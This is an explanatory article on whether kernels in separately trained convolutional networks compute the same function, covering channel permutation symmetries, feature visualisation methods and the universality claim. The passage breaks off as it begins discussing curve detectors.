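# Whether Equally Important Kernels in Different Convolutional Networks Compute the Same Function

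## Kernels, networks and what it means to compute the same function

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images, and less often sound or text, by passing them through a stack of layers. Most of the computation uses small blocks of numbers called kernels, or filters. Training starts with random values for these numbers and adjusts them gradually until the network does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. These networks were the standard tool of computer vision for years, and newer designs have replaced them only in some uses.

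Two networks trained separately often perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from different random starting points. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Scores that close suggest that the networks might contain the same kernels. Researchers can score each kernel's importance and make a picture of what activates it. Whether the most important kernels from two networks, or two kernels whose pictures look alike, are the same depends on what "the same" means, and the way a convolutional layer works makes that hard to define.

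### How a convolutional layer works

A grey photograph is a grid of brightness values, and a kernel is, in the simplest case, a smaller grid of weights. The program lays the kernel over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it shifts the kernel one place along and repeats. A worked example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a 3 × 3 image and a 2 × 2 kernel:

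```
image       kernel      output
0 1 2       0 1         19 25
3 4 5       2 3         37 43
6 7 8
```

The top-left output is 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19. The kernel fits into the image in four places, so there are four outputs. Padding the edges of the image with zeros can make the output as large as the input. Multiplying and summing this way is technically a cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the kernel first. The difference doesn't matter for learned kernels, because training would arrive at the flipped version.

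The layer then adds one number, the bias, to every value in the grid and applies a nonlinearity, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. With a bias of −30, the four outputs above become −11, −5, 7 and 13, and after the ReLU they are 0, 0, 7 and 13. The final grid, called a feature map, shows where the image strongly matches the kernel. A kernel, its bias and its ReLU together make up one unit, or channel, and the response one can measure is that of the whole unit. Without the ReLU, two convolutions in a row would be equivalent to a single larger one.

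A kernel with two weights, 1 and −1, detects changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Applied along a row that goes from light (1) to dark (0) and back, 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, it gives 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0. The output is 0 where neighbouring pixels are equal, 1 at the step from light to dark, and −1 at the step back. The ReLU then replaces the −1 with 0, leaving only the response to the light-to-dark step.

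A colour image consists of three grids, one each for red, green and blue, and each grid is an input channel. A kernel for such an image has a separate two-dimensional slice for each input channel. Each slice moves across its own channel, and the layer adds the results. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* extends the example above with a second channel containing the numbers 1 to 9 and a second slice containing 1, 2, 3, 4. At the top-left position, the second slice contributes 37, which added to the earlier 19 makes 56. The full output is 56, 72, 104, 120. Below, "kernel" means the whole block of slices that produces one output channel.

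A layer holds many kernels, all applied to the same input, and their feature maps become the input channels of the next layer. The first layer in the networks that Li and colleagues trained has 96 kernels and the second has 256, so each second-layer kernel has 96 slices. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, give a general formula for such a layer. With a ReLU, the value of output channel *j* at position *p* is

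$$\text{output}_j(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_{k}\sum_{u} K_{jk}(u)\, h_k(p+u)\Big)$$

where *h*ₖ is input channel *k*, *u* runs over the positions in the kernel's window, *K*ⱼₖ is the slice of kernel *j* for channel *k*, and *b*ⱼ is the bias.

### Why a deep kernel means nothing on its own

In the first layer, the *h* in that formula is the image. Its channels are red, green and blue in every network, so people can tell roughly what a first-layer kernel detects by looking at it. In later layers, *h* is the previous layer's output. The region of the image that affects each output also grows with depth. When one 2 × 2 kernel follows another, the second kernel's output depends on nine pixels, which reach it only through the earlier kernels.

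*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares interpreting a network's weights to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where an engineer learns little from an instruction without knowing what each register holds. One unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, responds to cars because its weights combine window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field with wheel detectors below. If the corresponding channels in another network detected fur and sky, the same weights would produce a detector of fur above sky.

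A two-channel network can show both this dependence and a second complication. Its first layer has two kernels, (1, −1) for light-to-dark steps and (−1, 1) for dark-to-light steps. Its second layer has one kernel with a single weight per channel, 2 for channel 1 and 5 for channel 2. The input is the same row of pixels as before, 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1.

| Network | Channel 1 detects | Channel 2 detects | Second-layer weights | Output |
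|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | light to dark | dark to light | 2, 5 | 0 2 0 0 0 5 0 |
| First-layer kernels swapped | dark to light | light to dark | 2, 5 | 0 5 0 0 0 2 0 |
| Second-layer weights swapped too | dark to light | light to dark | 5, 2 | 0 2 0 0 0 5 0 |

Swapping only the first-layer kernels changes the function of the image that the second-layer kernel computes, even though that kernel's weights stay the same. Swapping the second-layer weights as well restores the original output for every possible input, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't affect the total.

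Deng and colleagues show the same for convolutional layers of any width. Reordering a layer's channels does not change the network's function if the kernel slices that take those channels as input are reordered to match. A layer with 96 channels has 96 factorial such orderings, about 10¹⁵⁰. For whole networks, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count 10³⁵¹⁶⁰ equivalent orderings of the image classifier VGG16 and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ of another, ResNet50. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸² atoms. Only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting point of a training run, determines which of these orderings training reaches.

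Only whole channels can be reordered without changing the network's function. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that shuffling the positions inside a kernel changes what the network does. In networks like ResNet50, shortcuts add a layer's input directly to a later output, so the channels at both ends of a shortcut have to keep the same order. Apart from reordering, Deng and colleagues find only one smooth transformation of the weights that preserves the function of every network of a given design, which is rescaling channels.

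The numbering of kernels within a layer is therefore arbitrary. Kernel 7 in one network need not correspond to kernel 7 in another, and the matching kernel, if there is one, could be anywhere in the layer. Comparing kernels across networks requires finding the pairs first, for example by checking which units respond most similarly to the same images, as Li and colleagues did.

### What "different networks" can mean

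The smallest difference between two networks is the random seed. The networks share a design and a training set, but they differ in their starting weights and usually in the order of the training images. In a very simple case, the seed hardly matters. Dive into Deep Learning has an exercise in which training has to recover the edge kernel (1, −1) from examples of its input and correct output. Four runs, each in a different software library and from its own random start, all end within about 0.1 of the right weights. But the exercise trains a single kernel directly on that kernel's correct output, whereas a real network is trained only on the correct final answer, and its kernels can divide the work in many ways.

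Changing the training set alters which features are worth detecting. Changing the architecture also makes kernels harder to compare, because the two networks may have different numbers of layers and kernels of different sizes. A 3 × 3 kernel with 64 slices cannot have the same weights as a 5 × 5 kernel with 96, and it may be unclear which layers to compare. One can still feed both networks the same photographs and compare their responses.

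### Five senses of "the same"

Two units in different networks can be the same in at least five ways.

- Same weights: the kernels, and the biases, hold equal numbers.
- Same response to every possible input: whatever grid of pixels one feeds in, including pure noise, both units give the same feature map.
- Same response to natural images: the feature maps agree on photographs of the kind the networks exist to process.
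- Same picture: a given visualisation method produces the same image for both.
- Same effect on the network's output: removing or altering either unit changes its network's answers in the same way on the same images, and not merely by the same amount on average.

In practice, each of these comes in degrees. For example, *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares the kernel weights of twenty networks of one design, all trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. The first network's weights had a correlation of 1.00 with those of two others and between 0.16 and 0.26 with those of the remaining seventeen. The low correlations are hard to interpret alone, because the same kernels numbered differently would also produce low correlations unless someone had matched them first.

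Equal weights guarantee equal responses in the first layer, as Ainsworth and colleagues point out, provided the biases are also equal. In deeper layers they guarantee this only if the earlier layers of both networks produce the same channels in the same order. Equal responses also imply equal weights in the first layer, unless the units never respond. When a first-layer unit responds, its output changes linearly with each pixel, and the slopes are its weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), gives the example of two ReLU units that always output zero, one with weight 0 and bias 0 and the other with weight 0 and bias −1. In deeper layers, units with equal responses can have different weights simply because the channels they receive are in a different order. The survey lists conditions under which the function of an entire ReLU network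 determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, and reports that exceptions become rarer as networks get wider and more common as they get deeper.

Units that agree on every possible input also agree on natural images, but units that agree on natural images may differ on other inputs. Photographs are a tiny part of all possible pixel grids, and nothing in ordinary training constrains how a unit responds to the rest. Zhao and colleagues distinguish agreement on each item of data from agreement on average over a whole distribution. The second is weaker, though easy to mistake for the first. Two units can have the same average response over a million photographs while responding to different photographs.

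Two units that agree on every input also have the same picture if the method, settings and starting image are the same, because the usual methods use only a unit's responses. Agreement on natural images guarantees the same picture only when the picture is itself a natural image, such as the photograph that excites the unit most. Synthesised pictures can still differ. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose synthetic picture shows a doughnut. Two units can also have the same picture but compute different functions, because a picture shows an input at which the response is high, and two functions can peak at the same input and differ nearly everywhere else. The paper defines a visualisation method as unreliable if two units can share a picture and still behave differently on the relevant images.

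A unit's effect on the output is a separate matter, because it depends on what later layers do with the unit's response. In the two-channel example, the light-to-dark detector enters the output with weight 2. Another network could contain the same detector with weight 5, or with weight 0, in which case removing it would change nothing. Units that respond identically can differ in their effect even when the two whole networks compute the same function. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, describe how a network can replace one unit with several copies that share its outgoing weight. If a unit with weight 2 is split into two copies with weight 1 each, the network's output stays the same and each copy responds as the original did, but removing one copy changes the output only half as much as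 removing the original would have.

Theiss and colleagues also compared small networks that solve the exclusive-or problem (answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on). Some pairs computed exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated internal representations, and other pairs computed different functions with highly correlated ones. These networks have one hidden layer and no convolutions, and the comparison concerns which inputs produce similar activity across a whole layer, so it bears on single kernels only indirectly. It does show that, in general, we can't infer matching outputs from matching internal representations, or the reverse. The inference is safe in the extreme case where two networks have the same weights, apart from how their channels are numbered, because each pair of corresponding units is then the same in all five senses.

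### The question

Importance is a score for how much a unit matters to its network, and different ways of computing it give different scores. Feature visualisation is any method that makes a picture of what a unit responds to. The most common is activation maximisation, which adjusts an input image until the unit responds as strongly as possible.

A kernel in one network and a kernel in another may have equal importance, similar pictures, or both. Here, "compute the same function" mainly means that the two units respond in the same way to natural images, or that they have the same effect on their networks' outputs. Equal weights are too strict a test beyond the first layer, if only because the channels may be numbered differently, and no experiment can cover every possible input. The question also assumes that single kernels are the right things to compare, which may be wrong. Dive into Deep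 Learning warns that training optimises channels to be jointly useful, so a particular mixture of several channels, rather than any one of them, may detect an edge.

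## How a kernel is visualised

### Plotting the weights

The simplest way to visualise a kernel is to plot its weights. The red, green and blue slices of a first-layer kernel, scaled to the range a screen can show, form a small colour image. Many of these images show stripes at some angle, a pattern typical of edge detectors. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) used such plots to find faults in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first-layer kernels held very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the kernels from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four. The new first layer had more distinctive kernels and fewer dead ones, and the share of images whose correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 18.2% to 16.5%.

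Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) point out in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* that plotting the weights is of little use after the first layer, because the inputs are no longer pixels. Even comparing first layers can mislead, because it misses detectors that appear only in later layers. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network built only from convolutions and found the usual striped detectors in its third layer, not its first.

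### Collecting the patches that excite a unit

Researchers can visualise a unit in any layer by running the network on a large collection of photographs and keeping the patches to which the unit responds most strongly, usually nine. The patches are real images, so what they show cannot be an artefact of optimisation.

The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists several weaknesses of visualising a unit with the patches from an image collection that excite it most. The collection may not contain the image that would excite the unit most. If the top patches show a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The top nine patches may also all show one kind of thing when the unit responds to others too.

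Patches from different networks also show different amounts of the scene. Yu and colleagues report that a unit in the last convolutional layer depends on a region 151 pixels wide in AlexNet and 196 pixels wide in VGG, a deeper network. In the second layer, the widths are 47 pixels for AlexNet and 5 for VGG. The patches for two units that respond to the same texture can therefore look quite different.

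### Projecting activity back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know which part of a patch causes the response. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, runs the layers of a trained network backwards. It has to account for max-pooling, which many networks use to shrink a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass on one photograph. The program then sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one under study, and works back one layer at a time:

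1. Unpooling. During the forward pass the program recorded where in each window the largest value stood. These records are called switches. On the way back, the signal goes to that place and the rest of the window gets zeros.
2. Rectifying. Negative values become zero.
3. Filtering. The program convolves the result with the layer's own kernels, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value back over the positions it came from.

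The projection produces an image that resembles a piece of the photograph, with the parts that contributed most to the unit's response standing out. The nine patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer unit looked as if they had little in common, but their projections all showed the grass in the background. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the photograph. The unit's response dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection.

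A deconvnet is close to a more familiar calculation, the gradient, which gives the change in a unit's response for a small change in each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) works through the layers one by one and finds that the two differ only at the ReLU. Springenberg and colleagues combined both rules in a method they named guided backpropagation. Suppose that three ReLUs received 2, −1 and 3 on the forward pass, and that the signal coming back to them is 5, 4 and −2:

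| Method | What passes back through the ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | signal where the forward input was positive | 5, 0, −2 |
| Deconvnet | signal where the signal itself is positive | 5, 4, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | signal where both are positive | 5, 0, 0 |

The choice of visualisation method matters when networks differ in design. Springenberg and colleagues' network had no pooling and so no switches. Without switches, the deconvnet produced nothing recognisable for the network's highest layers, whereas guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without them. Two networks could therefore contain much the same units and still give deconvnet pictures of very different quality because only one of them uses pooling.

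Yu and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind between AlexNet and VGG. They projected back all of a layer's activity at once and saw that AlexNet's last convolutional layer kept more of the irrelevant background. Their finding concerns whole layers and comes from looking at examples. All of these projections also depend on the starting photograph, so they explain a unit's response to one image and not the unit in general.

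### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation needs no photograph. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, partly because they wanted to compare what different designs of network had learned. They looked for the input *x* of a fixed length ρ that gives the largest response *f*(*x*):

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} f(x)$$

Here *f* is the unit's total input, before the nonlinearity. Without a limit on the image's length, the problem would often have no solution, because raising the contrast can increase the response indefinitely. The search starts from random pixels. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the response with respect to the pixels, moves the image a small step along it, and rescales the image to the fixed length. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights, which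 stay fixed here.

Most later work replaces the fixed length with a penalty *R*(*x*) that is large for images the researcher considers implausible. Nguyen and colleagues write the objective and the update as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(f(x) - R(x)\big), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of the steps.

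In the first layer, one can work out by hand which input maximises a kernel's response. Take a kernel with two weights, *w* = (3, 4), and leave out the bias and the ReLU. Its response to a pair of pixels is 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂. Among inputs of length 1, (1, 0) gives 3, (0, 1) gives 4, and (0.6, 0.8) gives the maximum, 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. That input is the kernel divided by its length, so the picture is the kernel itself, and activation maximisation adds nothing to a plot of the weights. Using the penalty *R*(*x*) = 2.5(*x*₁² + *x*₂²) instead of fixing the length gives the same answer. Even in this simple case, the picture doesn't show the kernel's length or the unit's bias. The kernel (6, 8), for example, has the same picture but responds twice as strongly.

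### Why the picture of a deeper unit is not its kernel

The argument for (3, 4) relies on the response being a weighted sum of the pixels. A deeper unit's response is a weighted sum of channels, and not every combination of channel values can occur.

The two-channel network from the previous section, with its weights of 2 for light-to-dark steps and 5 for dark-to-light steps, shows what goes wrong. For neighbouring pixels *p* and *q*, the output is

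$$f(p,q) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(p-q) + 5\,\text{ReLU}(q-p)$$

If the channels could take any values, the best input would be proportional to the kernel, (2, 5), with both channels active. No image can activate both, because one pair of pixels cannot get darker and lighter at the same time. If brightness is measured from mid-grey, so that it can be negative, and inputs are again limited to length 1, the best image is (−0.71, 0.71), a dark-to-light step with a response of 7.07. But a search that starts from an image whose left pixel is lighter follows the gradient to (0.71, −0.71), where the response is 2.83, and stops there because every small change lowers the response. The picture therefore depends on the starting point, and neither picture shows that the unit responds to both kinds of step.

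An older shortcut adds up the first-layer kernels, each multiplied by its weight in the second-layer kernel. For this network that gives 2 × (1, −1) + 5 × (−1, 1) = (−3, 3), which is a dark-to-light detector. The response to light-to-dark edges is lost because the shortcut leaves out the nonlinearities between the layers, and Erhan and colleagues object to it for this omission.

It is less clear how much the starting point matters in practice. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit in two kinds of network that preceded today's convolutional ones. On 28 × 28 images of digits and 12 × 12 patches of photographs, most starts led to roughly the same picture, which surprised them. On 20 × 20 patches, the searches no longer led to a single best input. Ten years later, Nguyen and colleagues still reported that different random starts often end in similar images, even for units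 known to respond to several things, such as one that detects both human and lion faces.

Searches from different starting images can agree even if a unit has more than one preferred pattern. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) addresses this by optimising several images at once and rewarding differences between them. One unit in InceptionV1, whose single image looked like the top of a dog's head, responded mainly to fur texture, and even to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. If two networks both contained this unit, a search for a single image could produce a cat in one network and a car in the other.

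### Why unregularised pictures look like noise

Plain gradient ascent on an image of ordinary size usually produces something like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show an example for the "bell pepper" output of a version of AlexNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person can't recognise anything in it.

Natural photographs consist mostly of gradual changes in brightness, with fine detail in a few places. Nothing in the response *f* favours images with that structure, and training has not constrained how the unit responds to images without it. Olah and colleagues say the cause of the noise is not fully understood, but they suspect in particular the steps that shrink feature maps (pooling, and convolutions that move several pixels at a time). These steps add a checkerboard pattern to the gradient as it is propagated back to the pixels.

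All the remedies add some assumption about what images look like.

The program blurs the image slightly at every step, or penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. This removes the static but also weakens real edges, so a smoothing penalty fades the pictures of some kernels and leaves others untouched. For example, take an image of two pixels and let the penalty be ½(*x*₁² + *x*₂²) + μ(*x*₁ − *x*₂)², where μ sets the strength of the smoothing. With μ = 0, the best input for the edge kernel (1, −1) is (1, −1). With μ = 1 it is (0.2, −0.2), which has a fifth of the contrast. The best input for the kernel (1, 1), which measures overall brightness, is (1, 1) whatever μ is. Bilateral filters, which blur everything except strong edges, reduce this fading somewhat.

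**Random shifts.** Before each step, the program moves, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so the search maximises the average response over many such changes. Columns of alternating black and white pixels turn into their own negative when shifted by one pixel, so a response that depends on their exact position collapses, while a wheel shifted by one pixel is still recognisable. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

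**Fourier parametrisation.** The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole frame to flicker from one pixel to the next. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. Instead of adjusting pixels, the program adjusts the numbers *z* that describe the waves and converts them back:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

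The factors *w* are larger for low-frequency waves, so equal steps in *z* change the broad structure of the image more than the fine detail. Fine detail can still build up if successive gradient steps keep adding to it. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only reaches the same local maxima faster or also leads to different ones.

**Learned image priors.** Here a second network, a generator *G*, has learned to turn a short code *h* into a realistic image, and the search runs over codes:

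$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(f(G(h)) - R(h)\big)$$

Using a generator makes the pictures far more realistic, but a realistic detail may come from the generator rather than the unit. Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence that the pictures do not simply reflect the generator's training data. When they trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the pictures of its units had the swapped colours, although the generator had been trained on normal photographs.

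**Fixing the magnitudes.** Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a method called MACO because the Fourier method broke down on newer networks. They averaged the spectra of pictures for all 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer (ViT), a design that splits an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. The pictures had much more fine detail than real photographs do. Pictures from the older networks LeNet and VGG did not have this excess. MACO fixes every wave's magnitude *r* at its average over a set of natural images 𝒟 and adjusts only the phases φ:

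$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

where τ is a random change to the image. Experiments on human vision motivated the choice, since people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs two random changes (cropping and added noise) where the earlier method used about a dozen on VGG, and it has no penalty strength to tune. It still makes an assumption, and a fairly rigid one. Every picture has the spectrum of an average photograph, including the picture of a unit that responds best to a plain blue field, whose spectrum is nothing like that.

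### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. DiffExplainer and DEXTER, both from 2025, adjust the text prompt of such a model until its images strongly activate the chosen unit. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that adjusting a prompt works better for a network's outputs, which have names, than for its internal features, which may not be describable in words.

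Their own proposal gives up on finding a single best image. The highest peak of a function can be quite untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet nobody will ever see it. Zhou and colleagues look for a whole distribution *q* of images that excite the unit to a given average level *m* while staying as close as possible to the distribution *p* of natural images:

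$$\min_q \; \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[s(x)] \ge m$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the response, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* departs from *p* (it is zero when they are equal). They call this the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle. The constraint is soft because it applies to the average and not to every image. The solution reweights natural images by their responses:

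$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where β sets how strongly the response counts and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that only three images exist:

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response *s* | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Share among natural images | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Keep every image with *s* above 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Reweight with β = 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
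| Activation maximisation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A cut-off returns mostly images that barely pass it. Activation maximisation returns C every time. Reweighting favours C but keeps the others in proportion.

Nobody can list all natural images, so Zhou and colleagues approximate *q* with a method they call EnergyDPS (energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling). At each denoising step, the program predicts the finished image, measures the unit's response to it, and nudges the current image along the gradient of that response, with a strength proportional to β.

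Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on learned features of a convolutional version of DINOv3, a large vision model. The features came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions, so they are not single kernels. For 100 random features, four people rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a shared idea, without knowing which method had made them. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, DiffExplainer 1.95 and MACO 1.92. Two AI raters also ranked EnergyDPS first. It scored higher on automatic measures of image quality too, but this is weaker evidence because a diffusion model produces natural-looking images almost by design. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns to which the model does respond. The method is also slower than MACO and uses more memory.

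### Comparing two networks fairly

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues named two obstacles to comparing networks through pictures. The image prior may suit one network better than another, and networks with different designs, especially different depths, often need different settings to produce their best pictures.

The generator they describe illustrates the first obstacle. It had learned to invert the internal features of one version of AlexNet, so a comparison between that network and another would use a prior derived from only one of them. A hand-made penalty is also a prior. Zhou and colleagues show that maximising *f*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*), where λ is the strength of the penalty, amounts to assuming that an image has probability proportional to *e*^(−λ*R*(*x*)). The resulting picture therefore depends on both the unit's response and the penalty.

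The second obstacle exists even between networks that compute the same function. Multiplying a channel by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but a penalty that suited the old channel is now ten times too weak. In the two-pixel example, the kernel (30, 40) with the old penalty gives (6, 8) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The β of EnergyDPS has the same problem. A fixed length or MACO's fixed magnitudes avoid it, because multiplying a function by ten doesn't change where its maximum is.

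A fair comparison would therefore use one prior that comes from neither network and set its strength for each unit relative to that unit's own responses. Zhou and colleagues do something similar when they compare methods, tuning each method until its pictures excite a feature about as much as the four ImageNet photographs that excite that feature most. The same rule would work between networks, where raw responses are not comparable. The comparison should also maximise the same quantity in both networks, since maximising the response at one position can give a different picture from maximising the response of a whole channel. It should use several starting points and allow for units that depend on regions of different sizes.

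In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied the same Fourier method and settings, with 1,000 steps, to three convolutional networks and a ViT. The smallest network, MobileNet, gave crowded pictures with many small ladybugs or butterflies, while the ViT gave vague, diffuse ones. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this difference to the networks' designs, with MobileNet relying on local features and the ViT combining information from the whole image. They may be right, but they judged the pictures by eye, and they also report that optimisation gets harder as networks grow. The ViT was the largest of the four, and Fel and colleagues had already found that the Fourier method works badly on ViTs. Using the same settings for all four networks does not make the comparison fair if those settings suit one network better.

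In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) took 1,000 photographs and found the six units that contributed most to the network's answer for each. For each photograph, they then used MACO to make one picture that excited all six units, and gave that picture to the same network. The table shows how often the network repeated its original answer, first for ordinary units and then for features from a sparse autoencoder.

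| Network | Ordinary units | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50, trained without labels (DINO) | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| ViT | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Small ViT, trained without labels (DINO) | 0.08 | 0.89 |

Pictures of ordinary units work for the convolutional networks but fail for the transformers. Yamauchi and colleagues think that transformers spread each feature over many units. The last column supports this, since MACO succeeds on the same ViTs when the features are different, so the optimiser is probably not the cause of the failure. Comparing the networks is still difficult, because the change that improves the transformers' pictures makes those of every convolutional network worse. The two ResNet-50s also differ, although they share a design.

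Later work has solved only part of the problem. MACO removes the penalty strength and takes its prior from photographs rather than a network, so one recipe can be used on many designs, but Yamauchi and colleagues found that the quality of its images still varies widely. EnergyDPS has a more realistic prior, but Zhou and colleagues tested it on only one network. The problem is smallest for two networks of the same design trained from different seeds, which have the same depth, pooling and receptive field sizes. Even then, two equivalent units can produce different images because of the scale of the channels and the starting point of the search.

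## The view that different networks learn the same kernels

In the strongest version of this view, which researchers call universality, networks trained on images learn the same detectors whatever their starting weights, design or task. The seed of a training run then affects little besides the order of the kernels. Most researchers accept this claim for first layers, and the argument for deeper layers starts from that case.

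### Edges and colours in the first layer

Most first-layer kernels in a network trained on photographs are Gabor filters, blobs of colour or pairs of contrasting colours. Gabor filters are patterns of stripes that fade towards the sides of the kernel, and they respond to edges at a particular angle. Two networks rarely have exactly the same set of kernels. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that many first-layer kernels in InceptionV1 are copies of one template at different angles, sizes or hues. Another network may have copies of the same template at other angles.

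The likely reason is the structure of photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface, so they have nearly the same brightness. Suppose that two neighbours each have variance 1 and that their correlation is *r*. The eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, which are the combinations of the two pixels that are uncorrelated with each other, are (1, 1) and (1, −1):

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=(1+r)\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=(1-r)\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

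The first combination is overall brightness and the second is the edge kernel. With *r* = 0.95 and both scaled to length 1, their variances are 1.95 and 0.05. The difference between neighbours is therefore almost always close to zero, and a large difference usually marks a boundary between two surfaces. A network that has to find objects needs that information. Boundaries occur at every angle and distance, which would explain the many copies of the edge kernel. The red, green and blue values of a pixel are also strongly correlated, so the same reasoning gives a brightness signal and weaker signals for colour differences.

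None of this depends on the labels or the network's design, so it is unsurprising that edge kernels recur in different networks. They need not be in the first layer, however, and in Springenberg and colleagues' all-convolutional network they were not.

### The claim for deeper layers

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes the general claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of units, and is often just one unit. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The claim is looser than saying that networks learn the same kernels, because a curve detector that is one unit in one network and a mixture of three units in another would still count as a shared feature.

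They argue partly from continuity. If first-layer features recur across networks, and deeper layers also contain meaningful features, it would be odd for the recurrence to stop after one layer. And if two adjacent layers hold the same features in two networks, one would expect the weights between them to be similar too. They call the claim speculative but think a strong version is worth stating even if it turns out to be false. They compare it to the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

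To prove that different networks learn the same features, Olah and colleagues say, researchers would have to characterise several features carefully, show that those features and not just correlated ones form in many networks, and then show that the same weights connect them. Other researchers had already found highly correlated units in different networks, but correlated units can detect different things. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies, for example, would respond to many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues had not met this standard themselves, and they describe their own cross-network evidence as "anecdotal".

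### Curve detectors

The first example is a family of ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. All ten respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

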